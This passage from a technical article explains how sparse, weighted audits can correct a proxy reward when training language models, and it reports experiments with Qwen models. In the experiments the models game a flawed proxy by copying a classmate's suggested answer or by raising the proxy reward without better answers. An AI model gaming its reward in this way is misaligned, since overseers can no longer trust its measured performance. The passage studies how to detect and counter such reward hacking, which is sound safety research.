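The remaining option is to wait for more audits before each step. The program can average the gradients from 100 batches of 16 episodes and then take one step, instead of updating the model after every batch. At q = 0.01, these 1,600 episodes contain 16 audits on average, and the chance that they contain none is about one in ten million. An audit that would have contributed 6.25 times its gradient to the update from a single batch now contributes 1/16 of its gradient.

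When each step uses a large batch, clipping and Adam act on an average over many audits. In the earlier clipping example, the proxy pushes by −0.5 and the correction is +1. With a threshold of 1, the average push is −0.277 for batches of 16 episodes. It rises to 0.497 for batches of 1,600, close to the correct value of 0.5, provided the program adds up the gradients before it clips. In the Adam example, a β₂ of 0.95 left the model above 0.99 when the true optimum was 0. With 1,600 episodes per step, Adam's running average of squared gradients covers about 320 audits, and the model settles within 0.002 of the optimum.

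Developers can also fix the number of audits, for instance by choosing exactly 16 of the 1,600 episodes at random. The estimate stays unbiased because the proof uses only each episode's chance of an audit and doesn't require independent draws. A fixed count makes more difference in smaller batches. With exactly one audit per 100 episodes, every batch in the clipping example has a push of −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, which clipping doesn't change. With independent draws, 37% of these batches would contain no audit, 26% two or more, and clipping would reduce the average push to 0.27.

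Fixing the number of audits removes only the noise caused by variation in that number. The choice of episodes to audit is still random, and this adds more noise when episodes have very different gradients. If the proxy is wrong in 5% of episodes, a judge that checks 16 of them finds no error 44% of the time. A developer who trains on corrections should therefore count the nonzero ones when choosing the batch size.

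How much a larger batch slows training depends on the learning rate. If the learning rate was far below the stability limit, the developer can multiply both it and the batch size by 100, and training needs about as many episodes as before. For example, one step at 0.1 moves the model about as far as 100 steps at 0.001. But in the quadratic example with a curvature of 1, the limit rises only from 0.28 to 1.88 when the batch size grows from 16 to 1,600. A developer who was already training near the limit can therefore raise the learning rate only about sevenfold while taking a hundredth as many steps for the same number of episodes, so the model moves about 15 times less per episode.

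In reinforcement learning, waiting also prevents the proxy from pushing the model towards a cheat between audits, because all 1,600 episodes come from the same version of the model.

### Language models trained on weighted audits

Wang directly tested audit weights in language-model training. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions with one to three operations. Each prompt also included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a reward model fitted to 4,096 checked responses, and the other half was a bonus for giving the classmate's answer. A program that computed the true answer performed the audits, which Wang calls verifications.

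Each run used 25,600 responses over 200 steps, and Wang ran every method with three random seeds. With training on the proxy alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8% as the model learned to copy the classmate almost every time. In two of the three runs, accuracy was highest before training began. With every response audited, accuracy averaged 96.7% over the run and ended at 98.2%. The table shows the results (%) with random audits.

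| Reward used in training | Final, q = 0.05 | Run average, q = 0.05 | Final, q = 0.2 | Run average, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward if audited, otherwise proxy, no weights | 32.0 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 63.7 |
| Weighted true reward | 97.5 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Proxy plus weighted correction | 96.5 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 95.3 |
| Same, with adaptive audit rates | 98.2 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| Same, with adaptive rates and a recalibrated proxy | 98.1 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 95.8 |

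With the weights, about 1,300 audits were enough to bring the model's final accuracy close to that of full auditing. Using true rewards for 5% of responses without weighting them left the model almost as inaccurate as training on the proxy alone.

Reducing the variance made learning faster but had little effect on final accuracy, where the differences between the weighted methods are about as large as the variation between seeds. Over the whole run, weighting only the correction was clearly better than weighting the true reward. Recalibration helped a little more, probably because the original proxy gave a reward of at most 0.5 for a correct answer that differed from the classmate's, so even a perfect model would have needed large corrections. Adaptive audit rates, with a floor of 0.01, brought no clear gain by themselves.

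Methods that used the proxy also benefited from the 4,096 checks used to build its reward model. If these count as audits, the recalibrated method at q = 0.05 used 5,384 in total, about as many as the weighted true reward at q = 0.2. Its average accuracy was still higher (94.9% against 93.6%).

Wang used a version of Adam with β₂ = 0.95 and clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1, both of which can suppress audits. But each step had 128 responses, so at q = 0.05 it contained 6.4 audits on average, and only about one step in 700 contained none. Adam's running average of squared gradients covered about 128 audits. The training algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, but it skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel audit weights.

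In other experiments, Wang found tasks where an unbiased reward was not enough. A model read 16 sensor reports and answered a yes-or-no question whose answer depended on the product of one, two or three hidden events. Training with the proxy and weighted corrections, at audit rates between 12.5% and 17.5%, solved nine of ten versions of the task with one event, two with two events and none with three. Training with every answer audited solved none of five versions with two or three events, so sparse audits were not the main cause. The final reward gave too little information about which reports mattered. When Wang used part of the audit budget to reveal the hidden events and trained the model to predict them, it solved eight of ten versions with two events and eight with three.

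Wang, Du and colleagues tested rarer audits on Qwen3-1.7B, in a setting where the model could raise its proxy reward without improving its answers. An audited response received its true reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The fine was 50, 20 or 5 times the excess at audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, respectively. Each multiplier is the inverse of the audit rate, which keeps the average fine the same at every rate. The true reward was not scaled up in this way.

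After 600 steps, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with 2% of responses audited, and 71.4% with 20% audited. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised this share by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise, since the most negative advantage was −28.7 at the 2% rate and −7.5 at 20%. The 2% runs audited about ten of the 512 responses in each step. At the start of training, only about one response in ten exceeded the tolerance, so a typical step contained one fine.

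The comparison doesn't completely isolate the noise, because a higher audit rate also put more true rewards into training. In a test at 5% without fines, these rewards raised the share to only 68.0%. All runs had the same number of steps, so the 2% runs also had a tenth as many audits as the 20% runs. The bound for stochastic gradient descent suggests the 2% runs would have needed more steps to catch up.

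Moya and colleagues also got good results from partial audits. In their digit-replacement task, an audit correction raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Before applying the correction, they removed its component along the proxy's gradient so that the model would keep improving at passing the automatic check. Removing that component changes the direction of the update, so the experiment does not test whether an unbiased update is enough.

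Neither Wang nor Wang, Du and colleagues tested an average audit rate below 2%, and their steps averaged at least six audits. At an audit rate of q = 0.01, a developer would need 640 episodes per step to match the average of 6.4 audits in Wang's runs.
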